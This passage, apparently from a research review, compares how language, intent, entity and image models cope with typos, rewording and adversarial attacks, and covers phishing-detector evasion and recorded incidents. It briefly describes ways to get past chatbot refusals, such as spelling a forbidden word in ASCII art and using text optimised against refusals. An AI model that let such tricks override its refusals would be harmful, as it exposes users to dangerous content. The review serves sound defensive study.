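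The model wrote its clean versions in ordinary word tokens rather than letter by letter, so it probably wasn't following a rule such as "skip every second character". In a related model, Qwen3-14B, some attention heads (the components that select which tokens to draw on) drew mainly on the real characters. Zhuo and colleagues hypothesize that the model gradually recovers the meaning as the text passes through its layers. The results for long problems support this, since a fixed rule should work equally well at any length.

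### Slips on a real keyboard

Ordinary typing errors are less dense and less regular. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program called MulTypo that imitates them in 12 languages:

1. Choose words at random, with a probability proportional to the square root of their length, so that a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as a four-letter one.
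2. Choose a position in the word, favouring the middle and the end.
3. Hit a neighbouring key, add a letter, drop a letter, or swap two adjacent letters that a touch typist types with different hands.

The program does not change numbers, including number words such as "three". At a rate of 10%, it adds five errors to a 50-word problem. English-speaking judges found an average of 10 out of 15 of the altered sentences natural, compared with about 5 out of 15 from a simpler program that ignored the keyboard layout.

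Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They put errors in the task text but not in the instructions. At an error rate of 10%, Qwen's average score on reading comprehension fell from just over 50 to about 45, while its score on textual entailment hardly changed. Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at an error rate of 70%.

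They also compared three sources of errors using one model, Gemma 3 4B. The table gives its average accuracy on mathematics problems across languages. The Wikipedia errors come from Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues' collection.

| Errors per 100 words | Random errors | Wikipedia errors | Keyboard slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| 40 | 26.0% | 36.2% | 42.7% |
| 70 | 12.0% | 16.4% | 38.8% |

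Realistic typos hurt performance much less than random ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because the models' training text contained similar mistakes. It may also be because MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged. If the other two methods did not, some of their errors would have changed the problem itself, and an answer marked wrong could have been correct for the changed problem.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that typing errors harm reasoning more than classification. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, because a model that guesses among the three entailment labels gets about 33% right. Gemma 3 4B fell from 55.8% to 43.2% on entailment as keyboard slips increased from 10 to 70 per 100 words, losing more than half of its margin above chance. In mathematics, where guessing rarely gives the right answer, it lost 28% of its score over the same range.

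Larger models generally did better. At a rate of 10%, the smallest Gemma lost 9.9% of its score and the largest lost 3.7%. In the Qwen family, however, the smallest and largest both lost 5.7%, and the middle one lost 8.2%. Neither training models to follow instructions nor putting more worked examples in the prompt reduced the losses.

Zhao and colleagues report that English was consistently the most robust language. Their figures support this for Gemma and OLMo but not for Qwen, which lost 5.6% in English and less in French, German, Russian and Arabic. Qwen lost the most in Bengali, at 17.5%. The program also imitates only physical keyboards. On a phone, autocorrect may replace a misspelling with a correctly spelled but wrong word, so the model receives familiar tokens with a misleading meaning.

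### Instructions, sums and the word "not"

Small spelling changes in arithmetic problems barely affected the answers of much larger models. Otmakhova and colleagues tested five LLMs on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as including a word at least three times. They used the same measure as for entity recognition, the share of answers that switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The table gives the average of the five models for some of the 13 kinds of change.

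| Change | Arithmetic | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Capitalisation | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| Added words of opinion or courtesy | 0.6 | 7.1 |
| Casual style | 4.0 | 11.0 |
| Singaporean English | 3.0 | 12.8 |
| Shorter or longer text | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| Negation | 12.8 | 23.2 |
| Average of all 13 | 2.9 | 10.5 |

The spelling score for arithmetic is far smaller than the losses Zhao and colleagues report, partly because these spelling changes were minimal. Model size also matters. Llama 3.1's spelling score for arithmetic was 10.0 with 8 billion parameters and 2.0 with either 70 or 405 billion.

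Size helped much less with negation, where the three Llama models scored 22, 17 and 18. Some negations reverse a condition in the problem and so change the correct answer. A model that ignores the new "not" and repeats its old answer counts as not robust, whereas a typing error causes failure when the model changes an answer it should have kept. Otmakhova and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised some of the original problems. GPT-5 had the lowest score on arithmetic negation, 7.0, but scored 23.0 on negated instructions, about the same as the others.

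The higher scores for instructions may be partly due to the length of the replies. Even a harmless change to the prompt can lead a model to write a quite different text, which may then happen to use the required word only twice. As with entity recognition, Otmakhova and colleagues reported no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much of this is chance. Some failures do have a recognisable cause, such as when models confused the capital letters in an altered instruction with a request about capital letters in the reply.

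### Medical advice in a different tone

A change of tone can matter more in medical advice than in arithmetic. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked five LLMs and ten physicians the same three yes-or-no questions about patients: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed a test or referral. The researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite the cases so that the patient sounded either more emotional and colloquial or more hesitant and anxious. After excluding cases in which gender was medically relevant, they also made versions that swapped or removed the patient's gender. Each model answered three times, and the majority answer counted.

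The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians on the unaltered case. GPT-4o matched it 91.7% of the time, and individual physicians did so 90.5% of the time. With the emotional, colloquial tone, accuracy fell by 10.1 points for GPT-4o and 15.9 points for Qwen2.5-32B. MedGemma-27B, a model trained for medicine, had the lowest accuracy on the original cases, but its accuracy never fell by more than 3.6 points. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and the rewrites often increased this tendency.

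A rewrite can accidentally change the medical facts, such as by making pain sound worse. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, across all four kinds of rewrite.

| | Manage at home | Visit | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
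| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

The −0.7 for DeepSeek may be a misprint for −10.7, which would fit the overall average of −14.2 that Gourabathina and colleagues give for this model.

The selection of cases favours the physicians, because it removes those in which their majority decision changed. The models' losses are still informative, because random switches in both directions would largely cancel out in net accuracy, yet two of the models lost more than 12 points on whether a patient needed a visit. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged decision doesn't prove that two versions are medically equivalent.

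An earlier test, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), also found that gender and language style affected LLMs' treatment advice more than clinicians'. Neither result concerns typing errors. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) reports that LLMs handle typing errors better than earlier language software did, but that irrelevant details in a patient's account can mislead the models. Gourabathina and colleagues published their results in September 2026, but all five models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current chatbots is uncertain.

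### Repairing the message before answering

One defence is to have an LLM correct the message before answering it. Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, gave GPT-4o pairs of altered and original questions and had it write an instruction for turning the altered questions into the originals. The chatbot follows this instruction to repair a new question, then answers it using a second automatically written instruction. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, averaged over six sets of arithmetic problems. The model scored 84.3% on the unaltered problems.

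| Change | No defence | Examples of step-by-step reasoning | Repair, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled or wrong letters | 77.5% | 80.2% | 82.2% |
| Look-alike characters | 76.0% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| Neighbouring words swapped | 78.4% | 79.9% | 80.2% |
| Words that sound the same | 72.2% | 79.0% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant facts added | 58.9% | 58.4% | 74.0% |

For most changes, showing the model examples of step-by-step reasoning recovered a large part of the loss without any repair. This did not help when the change added irrelevant facts, such as the price of a clock in a problem about two people's ages, but repair recovered more than half of that loss. The repair instruction had an advantage because GPT-4o wrote it from examples of the same kinds of change as in the test, whereas real messages contain errors that nobody has listed in advance.

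Newer models lose less accuracy when letters are scrambled, which leaves less for the repair step to recover. On AQUA, a harder set of 254 multiple-choice problems, scrambled letters lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 74.0% to 57.9%, but GPT-4o fell only from 79.5% to 79.1% and o3-mini from 85.4% to 84.7%. With the repair step, o3-mini scored 84.3%. Because the set is small, each score has a margin of error of roughly 5 points, so the small differences for GPT-4o and o3-mini may be due to chance. Irrelevant facts still lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 8.7 points, of which the repair step recovered 7.1.

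Mu and colleagues also told GPT-3.5 Turbo to correct the errors and answer in a single step, which mostly did not help. With scrambled letters, its accuracy on one set of simple problems was 83.7%, compared with 89.2% with no defence and 94.7% with a separate correction step. Zhuo and colleagues found that a similar instruction did help against invisible characters. Telling Qwen3-30B to remove the noise and then answer raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and adding one example raised it to 78.8%. The two tests differed in both the model and the amount of damage to the text. GPT-3.5 Turbo could already read most of the misspelled problems, so correcting them in the same reply may have interfered with its answers more than it helped.

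An ordinary spellchecker takes less computation than either method but is less reliable. Mu and colleagues tried one that replaces each unknown word with the most common similar word, regardless of context. When letters were scrambled, it raised accuracy from 87.0% to 92.1% on one set of arithmetic problems but lowered it from 89.2% to 86.4% on another. Their own method scored about 95% or higher on both sets, but it used 1.74 to 3 times as many tokens per question as answering directly. A chatbot that mostly receives clean messages would use these extra tokens on every message but benefit only occasionally.

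### Limiting the possible replies

Noise sometimes spoils the form of a model's answer without affecting what the model knows. In *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) added stray spaces to multiple-choice questions, for example after "Answer:", and counted a reply as right only if it matched the correct option exactly. The accuracy of the small model Gemma 3 1B on questions about everyday knowledge fell from 43.0% to 0%. Random guessing would score higher, so the model had almost certainly stopped giving its answers in the expected form.

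At each step, their defence subtracts a penalty from the probability that the model gives to every token outside a list of permitted answers. It adds up the resulting scores over several steps and returns the permitted answer with the highest total. Together with a prompt that names the permitted answers, this brought Gemma 3 1B back to just over 40%. Llama 3.2 3B had fallen from 62.1% to 34.3% and recovered to 56.1%.

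These figures probably overstate how much of the damage from noise the defence undoes, because the two measures may also improve replies to clean questions. On a harder set of questions, Llama 3.2 3B scored 21.9% with noise and both measures, slightly more than the 21.3% it scored on clean questions with neither. If the measures do improve clean replies, the fair comparison would be with a clean score obtained using both.

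Constrained decoding works only if a developer can list every acceptable answer, so it doesn't help with free-text replies. It suits a chatbot that must return one of 60 intents or the name of an available tool. It can prevent a misspelled message from producing a tool name that doesn't exist, but the model can still choose the wrong tool.

### Pictures sent to a chatbot

In a chatbot that accepts images, the language model usually processes numbers from an image encoder like CLIP's alongside the user's words. If a change to the pixels shifts these numbers far enough, the model may fluently describe a different picture or answer a question as if it had been shown one. A spellchecker or repair prompt cannot fix this, because the error is not in the user's text. Blur and heavy compression also change the encoder's output, and they can remove details that a question depends on, such as the departure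 times in a photographed timetable.

CLIP loses much of its accuracy under attack, so wrong captions and answers are a realistic concern, but the test didn't measure how often they occur. In that test, the encoder had to choose one label from a list, whereas a chatbot can also use the wording of the question and its general knowledge. These could help the chatbot recover from a small shift, or lead it to a plausible answer that has little to do with the picture.

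Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, warn that the risks compound in models that combine text and images, because an attacker can exploit weaknesses in either input or in the way the model combines them. They also note that attackers can weaken a chatbot's trained refusals with text optimised for that purpose.

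## Whether image models are more exposed than text models in use

The risk to a model in use depends on how easily it fails under attack, who can reach it, and what they would gain by misleading it. Ordinary image classifiers lose nearly all their accuracy to changes that nobody can see, while text attacks usually leave visible traces and often spoil the meaning. Zhang and colleagues noted that pixels can change continuously and unseen, while words cannot. These differences affect how easily a model fails once someone attacks it, but they do not show on their own that image models are more at risk in use.

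### Continuous pixels and countable sentences

An image can be changed in too many small ways for anyone to test every version. A short text request with a fixed list of allowed substitutions has few enough variants that a developer can test them all before release and retrain the model on the failures.

An attacker can test all the variants of a short request too, without using gradients. A greedy search can take fewer than 100 queries, which is few even for a black-box attack on images. But the number of variants stays small only if the attacker keeps to a fixed list of substitutes. Misspelling words, inserting invisible characters or rewriting the whole request creates far more variants than a developer can test.

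Continuous input allows universal perturbations, which NIST describes as single faint patterns that cause errors on most images and often work on several network architectures. An attacker can prepare such a pattern in advance and use it without querying the target.

Discrete inputs have a similar weakness, however. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) reviews an attack on the antivirus product Cylance. Researchers recovered a list that the product used to protect harmless files from false alarms. When they inserted strings from the list into malicious files, the detector classified those files as harmless. Raff and colleagues call this a rediscovery of the "good word" attack on spam filters, in which a spammer adds words that are common in legitimate mail. According to NIST, researchers demonstrated adversarial examples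 against spam filters in 2004, about nine years before the work that made adversarial examples against image networks famous.

### When invisibility matters

Making a change invisible helps an attacker only if someone would otherwise notice it and act on it. Nobody reads a message to a booking assistant before the model does, so a misspelling works just as well as an invisible character. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) raises the same objection to attack research in general, arguing that a real attacker has no reason to keep a change imperceptible if a visible one works.

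Chen and colleagues also drop the requirement for text. They label each kind of change by who is likely to make it. Misspellings and look-alike letters can come from ordinary users or attackers, irrelevant additions come from attackers, and synonyms, changed word endings and restructured sentences come from ordinary users. If they are right, much of the research on word swapping measures how models cope with normal variation in language more than with attackers.

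Whether a perturbation is visible matters again when the attacker must deceive a person as well as a model. A phishing page, for example, has to get past a filter and then persuade its victim to type in a password. In a user study for a dissertation on phishing detection, Yuan found that people were more likely to notice adversarial pages that contained typing errors.

Text attackers can sometimes avoid this problem. NIST describes an attack in which a forbidden word appears as ASCII art, a picture built from keyboard characters. People can still read the word, but chatbots gave harmful information that they withheld when the word was in plain English. An attacker can also rewrite the code behind a web page without changing how the page looks to visitors, so a detector that reads the code receives a different input.

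Some image attacks are conspicuous. Raff and colleagues discuss a printed patch that, when worn on a hat, stops a face recognition system from identifying the wearer. A guard might well look more closely at someone wearing such a patch. The patch also worked much less well on models other than the one its designers had attacked.

### Nearly certain success, with full access

The evidence that undefended image models fail almost completely comes mostly from white-box tests. Raff and colleagues cite a study in which attackers succeeded every time with full knowledge of the model, but at most 33% of the time with imperfect knowledge in a realistic setting. Transfer tests by Mądry and colleagues also showed a large difference, since attacks using gradients from the wrong substitute model barely harmed their defended network.

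Raff and colleagues consider white-box evasion impractical against the average company because anyone with the access it requires could usually do the same damage more simply. To change a patient's diagnosis, for example, an intruder could edit the medical record instead of calculating a change to the scan. Raff and colleagues consider black-box and grey-box evasion realistic, and rate an attack as somewhat more likely when the attacker has partial knowledge. These ratings are their judgements, not measured frequencies.

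Full access is sometimes easy to get. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 study which found that 41% of mobile apps with machine learning did not protect their models at all. Many image classifiers also start from networks that anyone can download, which helps an attacker guess their design, but many intent and entity models start from published encoders too. Access therefore depends more on where a developer runs the model, and which published model it started from, than on whether it takes images or text.

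The case that image models are more vulnerable is strongest when an attack must preserve the correct answer. TextFooler seldom fooled BERT after Morris and colleagues tightened its filters to preserve meaning. Faint pixel changes rarely alter what an image shows, so under equally strict rules about meaning, an undefended image model looks easier to fool than a text classifier. Real attackers may not follow such rules. A spammer, for example, needs readers to understand the offer but can tolerate clumsy wording.

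Researchers have also spent more time on images. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% included experiments on image data, and only 5% considered malware, phishing or network intrusion. Just 20% tested real systems. Image models may have a reputation for fragility partly because people have tried harder to break them.

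### Who can reach the model, and why they would bother

Vulnerability is how easily a permitted change to its input makes a model err, and exposure is how likely it is that someone with a reason to cause errors can make such a change. A classifier that sorts a museum's own photographs, for example, can be very vulnerable but hardly exposed. The table describes typical conditions for the four kinds of model.

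| Model | Who controls the input | What an attacker can see and try | Camera or microphone | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | The person who uploads a picture or stands before a camera | Often only acceptance or rejection, with limited attempts | A camera in face checks and vehicles, usually none for uploads | A false identity, or banned content that reaches other people |
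| Intent recognition | The user, or anyone a voice assistant can hear | The resulting action, often over many attempts | A microphone for spoken requests | Usually none, unless the intent controls money or access |
| Entity recognition | The writer of the document | Often nothing | Usually none, though documents may pass through a scanner | Usually none, unless the tool screens or removes names |
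| Chatbot | The user, and the writers of pages it reads | The full reply, often over many attempts | None for typed messages | Restricted answers, or actions on someone else's account |

Customers who confuse a booking assistant mostly harm themselves, because they end up with the wrong ticket or none. Someone who gets a fraudulent payment past a filter, or a banned advertisement past a moderation system, profits from the error. Whether an intent model is a target for attack can therefore depend on the product that uses it.

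Attackers usually have little interest in entity recognition, but a tool that removes personal data from documents could be an exception. An employee who wanted to leak a customer's name could replace one of its letters with a digit, and a human reader would still understand it. The employee might have to guess which words the tool had marked. Apruzzese and colleagues call such systems invisible, because the people whose actions they assess may not know whether, when or why the system reacted.

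Someone other than the user can attack a voice assistant, for example by putting a command in a video that plays in the same room, and might gain from the action the device takes. NIST reports that Carlini and Wagner produced recordings that sounded very similar to ordinary ones but that a speech recognition model transcribed as any text they chose. Working products are harder to attack than models alone. Apruzzese and colleagues quote researchers who could not apply existing gradient methods directly to real speech recognisers and had to draw on their knowledge of audio instead.

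### Getting past the rest of the system

An attacker has to defeat the whole service, which may contain many components besides the model. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe how Facebook filters spam in four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second checks whether an account or access token is genuine, and the third looks for unusual behaviour. The fourth uses classifiers to examine the content, whether pictures or text.

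The first layer makes black-box attacks difficult because it blocks repeated queries over a short period. A blocked attacker usually cannot tell which layer caught the attempt. The service may also respond differently to two copies of the same post, so the attacker cannot easily learn whether a small change helped. These obstacles protect both image and text classifiers.

Components other than the model can make a system weaker. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack on image scaling, the step that shrinks a picture to the size a model accepts. The attack altered a picture so that resizing turned it into a different one. The model labelled the resized picture correctly, but the label was wrong for the picture that people saw. For text, a step before the model may instead help the defender. Zhang and colleagues point out that a spelling or grammar checker could undo an attacker's changes.

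Developers can also use measures that make attacks harder without making the model itself more robust. Raff and colleagues suggest requiring a credit card at sign-up, checking random samples of predictions by hand, and retraining the model often enough that an attack stops working before the attacker gains enough to justify the effort.

### How common attacks must be to justify a defence

Raff and colleagues use a simple formula to decide whether a robust model is worth its loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack succeeds on the ordinary model and none on the robust one. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

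p × A = z

For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks in 1% of inputs, z is 0.95 points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. Real accuracy losses are usually larger. At the same 95% accuracy, attacks would have to make up about 8.3% of all inputs to offset the average loss of 7.92 points that Bunzel found on CIFAR-10.

The result changes if a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error. The break-even point is then

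p / (1 − p) = z / (k × (A − z))

With k = 100, the threshold falls from 8.3% to about 0.09%, or one input in 1,100. A face check that controls access to bank accounts could easily meet this condition, but an app that sorts pet photos would not. The calculation leaves out the cost of training and overstates the benefit of robust models, since attacks still succeed against many of them.

### Tests against working detectors

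One well-documented test of working detectors is a 2021 contest, which Apruzzese and colleagues analysed using the organisers' data. Contestants received the code of ten phishing pages and had to alter it so that seven detectors no longer recognised the pages, without changing how they looked in a browser. An evasion counted as successful if the detector returned a phishing probability below 0.1. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

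The winning team therefore needed fewer than five queries for each of the 70 combinations of page and detector. It used expert knowledge of web pages rather than gradients, and visitors could not see its changes, even though the inputs were text. However, the contest gave attackers a precise score after every attempt, which a real phishing filter would be unlikely to do.

Query counts are also a poor measure of effort. One person working alone made 608 queries and finished in 12 days, while the two winners submitted their perfect solution on day 42. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the attack with the fewest queries took a long time. This is right in principle, but the winners had deliberately waited to see how others did, so the 42 days overstate their work. The team with 9,982 queries probably automated the search and may have put in little human effort.

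Less determined attacks do much less damage. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) tested phishing detectors against 12 kinds of evasion. Realistic attacks that needed few resources degraded performance by 3% to 10%, and some detectors were immune to the most realistic ones. A small loss can still matter for a filter that checks millions of pages, especially if each attempt takes almost no resources.

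Commercial text services have also failed under simple changes, including the invisible characters that had disrupted tools from several large companies by 2023. NIST also lists demonstrations against security products, including one in which researchers trained a copy of Proofpoint's email protection model and used it to learn how to evade the original. All these tests predate 2025, so they don't show how the products perform now, but they do show that secret parameters and discrete inputs were not enough to prevent successful attacks.

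### Recorded attacks and demonstrations

Official collections of attacks on AI systems mix attacks by criminals with demonstrations by researchers, so the number of cases in ATLAS, a catalogue maintained by the US research organisation MITRE, is not a count of crimes. MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes the new case studies in that release as based on "real-world attacks or realistic red teaming exercises", in which testers act as attackers. NIST states that the attacks it cites from ATLAS on malware detectors and email protection were research demonstrations that did not lead to real-world attacks.

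Raff and colleagues applied a stricter test to cases from ATLAS and well-known papers. They counted an attack as real only if it happened outside academia, against an organisation that did not want it, and with malicious intent. Many cases failed. In one, a badly configured web server exposed the code and training data of a face recognition service. The leak could have enabled white-box attacks, but it was an ordinary computer security lapse. They also excluded attacks that relied only on human effort, which suits a study of automated attacks but leaves out the kind of simple trick that criminals seem to prefer.

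The clearest real incidents in NIST's account concern images. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks for US state agencies. That figure does not count successes. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed pictures and videos of someone else to claim unemployment benefits. Prosecutors later said that a man in New Jersey had used wigs to get false driving licences through the service as part of a $2.5 million fraud. These incidents show that face checks attract attackers, but none of the methods NIST lists was a faint change to pixels, so the incidents are not evidence that attackers exploit the vulnerability that most image research measures.

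Apruzzese and colleagues examined the logs of a commercial phishing detector to learn more about attackers' methods. The detector combines several image classifiers that analyze a page's logo, layout and forms. An attacker cannot query it freely. To learn how it classified his page, he would have to subscribe to the product, visit the page and wait to see whether it appeared on a blocklist.

In July 2022, the detector marked 9,174 screenshots as uncertain for the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most. Two researchers had to go through 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. Attackers had changed the style of the company's name in 25 of the 100, blurred the logo in 23 and used cropping in 20. Others stretched the logo, left out the name or wrote "Passwrd" for "Password". Many pages combined several tricks.

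The researchers stopped once they had found these 100 pages, so the figure is neither the total number of attacks nor a success rate. The pages are about 2% of the uncertain pages reviewed. Pages that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked as uncertain, so the most successful attacks may be missing. Apruzzese and colleagues also admit that nobody can prove from a blurred logo how the attacker chose the blur. Still, most of the tricks are old ways of confusing software that reads text in images, and an attacker could try them without knowing anything about the model.

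A search of public records found even fewer examples. The AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022, but Apruzzese and colleagues found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Such a search misses reports that describe attacks in everyday words, and companies may not notice or disclose successful attacks.

### Why attackers choose simpler methods

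In a 2022 survey of 139 industrial practitioners, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues found evidence that people circumvent AI systems in practice. This is consistent with the phishing study, because a person can circumvent a classifier without calculating anything.

Cost most likely explains the lack of gradient attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who wrote in 2022 that the optimisation costs criminals less than building a tool that can produce many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common. Berlin also asked why a company should prioritise adversarial examples when so many other attacks already got past its detectors.

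More recent sources support the same conclusion but add little independent evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns network intrusion detection, repeats an earlier claim by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. It describes blind changes, made without knowing or querying the model, as more practical. In *MITRE ATLAS*, a talk on recent malicious attacks, Liaghati (2025) included attacks on the computers that host AI systems, which need not involve the model.

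Attackers who prefer simple methods could switch to complicated ones if the simple ones stop working or if software makes the complicated ones easy to use. The evidence on phishing pages, now four years old, supports defending against blurred logos and misspelled names first, but it gives little reason to assume that nobody will ever use the stronger attacks.

### Losses that cannot be ranked

The table gives one accuracy loss for each kind of model, with the conditions that produced it. Comparing these losses may not settle which kind is more exposed in use.

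| Model and task | Score before and after | Access to the model | What could change | How the inputs were chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 94.36%, 0% accuracy | Full | Every colour value, by up to 4/255 | Strongest change the attack found for each image |
| BERT, flight intents | 96.6%, 76.8% accuracy | None | Words outside the slot values | Synonyms picked by annotators |
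| RoBERTa-CRF, names | 92.4, 63.4 F1 | Predictions on single names | Nearly all names | Only names that tested models had got wrong |
| Qwen, reading comprehension | Just over 50, about 45 | None | Letters, at an error rate of 10% | Random keyboard slips |

The image classifier shows the largest loss, followed by named entity recognition, intent recognition and the chatbot model. But the attacker's access and the way inputs were selected also become less favourable to the attacker in much the same order. The ranking could therefore come largely from differences between the tests.

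The kind of average matters especially. Suppose that a single rewording makes an intent model fail on 20% of messages, close to the loss from synonyms in the table. If an attacker could try ten rewordings of each message and their failures were independent, at least one would succeed for

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

of messages. Real failures are not independent, because several rewordings may remove the same important word, so the true figure would probably be lower. But even a moderate average loss can hide a severe worst case, as Chen and colleagues found with random typing errors.

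The difference between average and worst-case performance can be even larger for images, so someone who tested all four models under mild random noise might find the image classifier the most robust.

The scores are also not directly comparable, because F1 is stricter than intent accuracy and guessing scores higher on some tasks than on others. Many text attacks also change the correct answer, so some attacks counted as successful did not cause the model to make an error.

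### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair test would have an image model and a text model make the same decision about the same content. For example, one model could judge the text of a suspicious message and the other a screenshot of it. Both would be trained on the same messages and be equally accurate on unaltered ones. The attackers would need the same access, number of queries and feedback. The tester would then count the messages that each model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

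The limit on how much an attacker may change the input is the hardest part to match, since no number of altered words corresponds to a change of 8/255 per pixel. A tester could instead accept an altered message or screenshot only if, say, 95% of readers gave it the same label as the original. Alternatively, the tester could give the image and text attackers the same budget of time and money. That would fit Apruzzese and colleagues' view that costs drive real attacks, and it would allow the crude tricks that criminals use.

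Sengupta and colleagues' test of intents and slots came close to a fair comparison for two of the four kinds of model, but their annotators left the slot values unchanged, which protected slot recognition more than intent recognition. An image-text model such as CLIP could be used to compare images with text, since it can match either a photograph or a written description to the same set of labels. Researchers have attacked both of its inputs, but the results on image labels and text classification come from different tasks, so they do not show which input is easier to attack.
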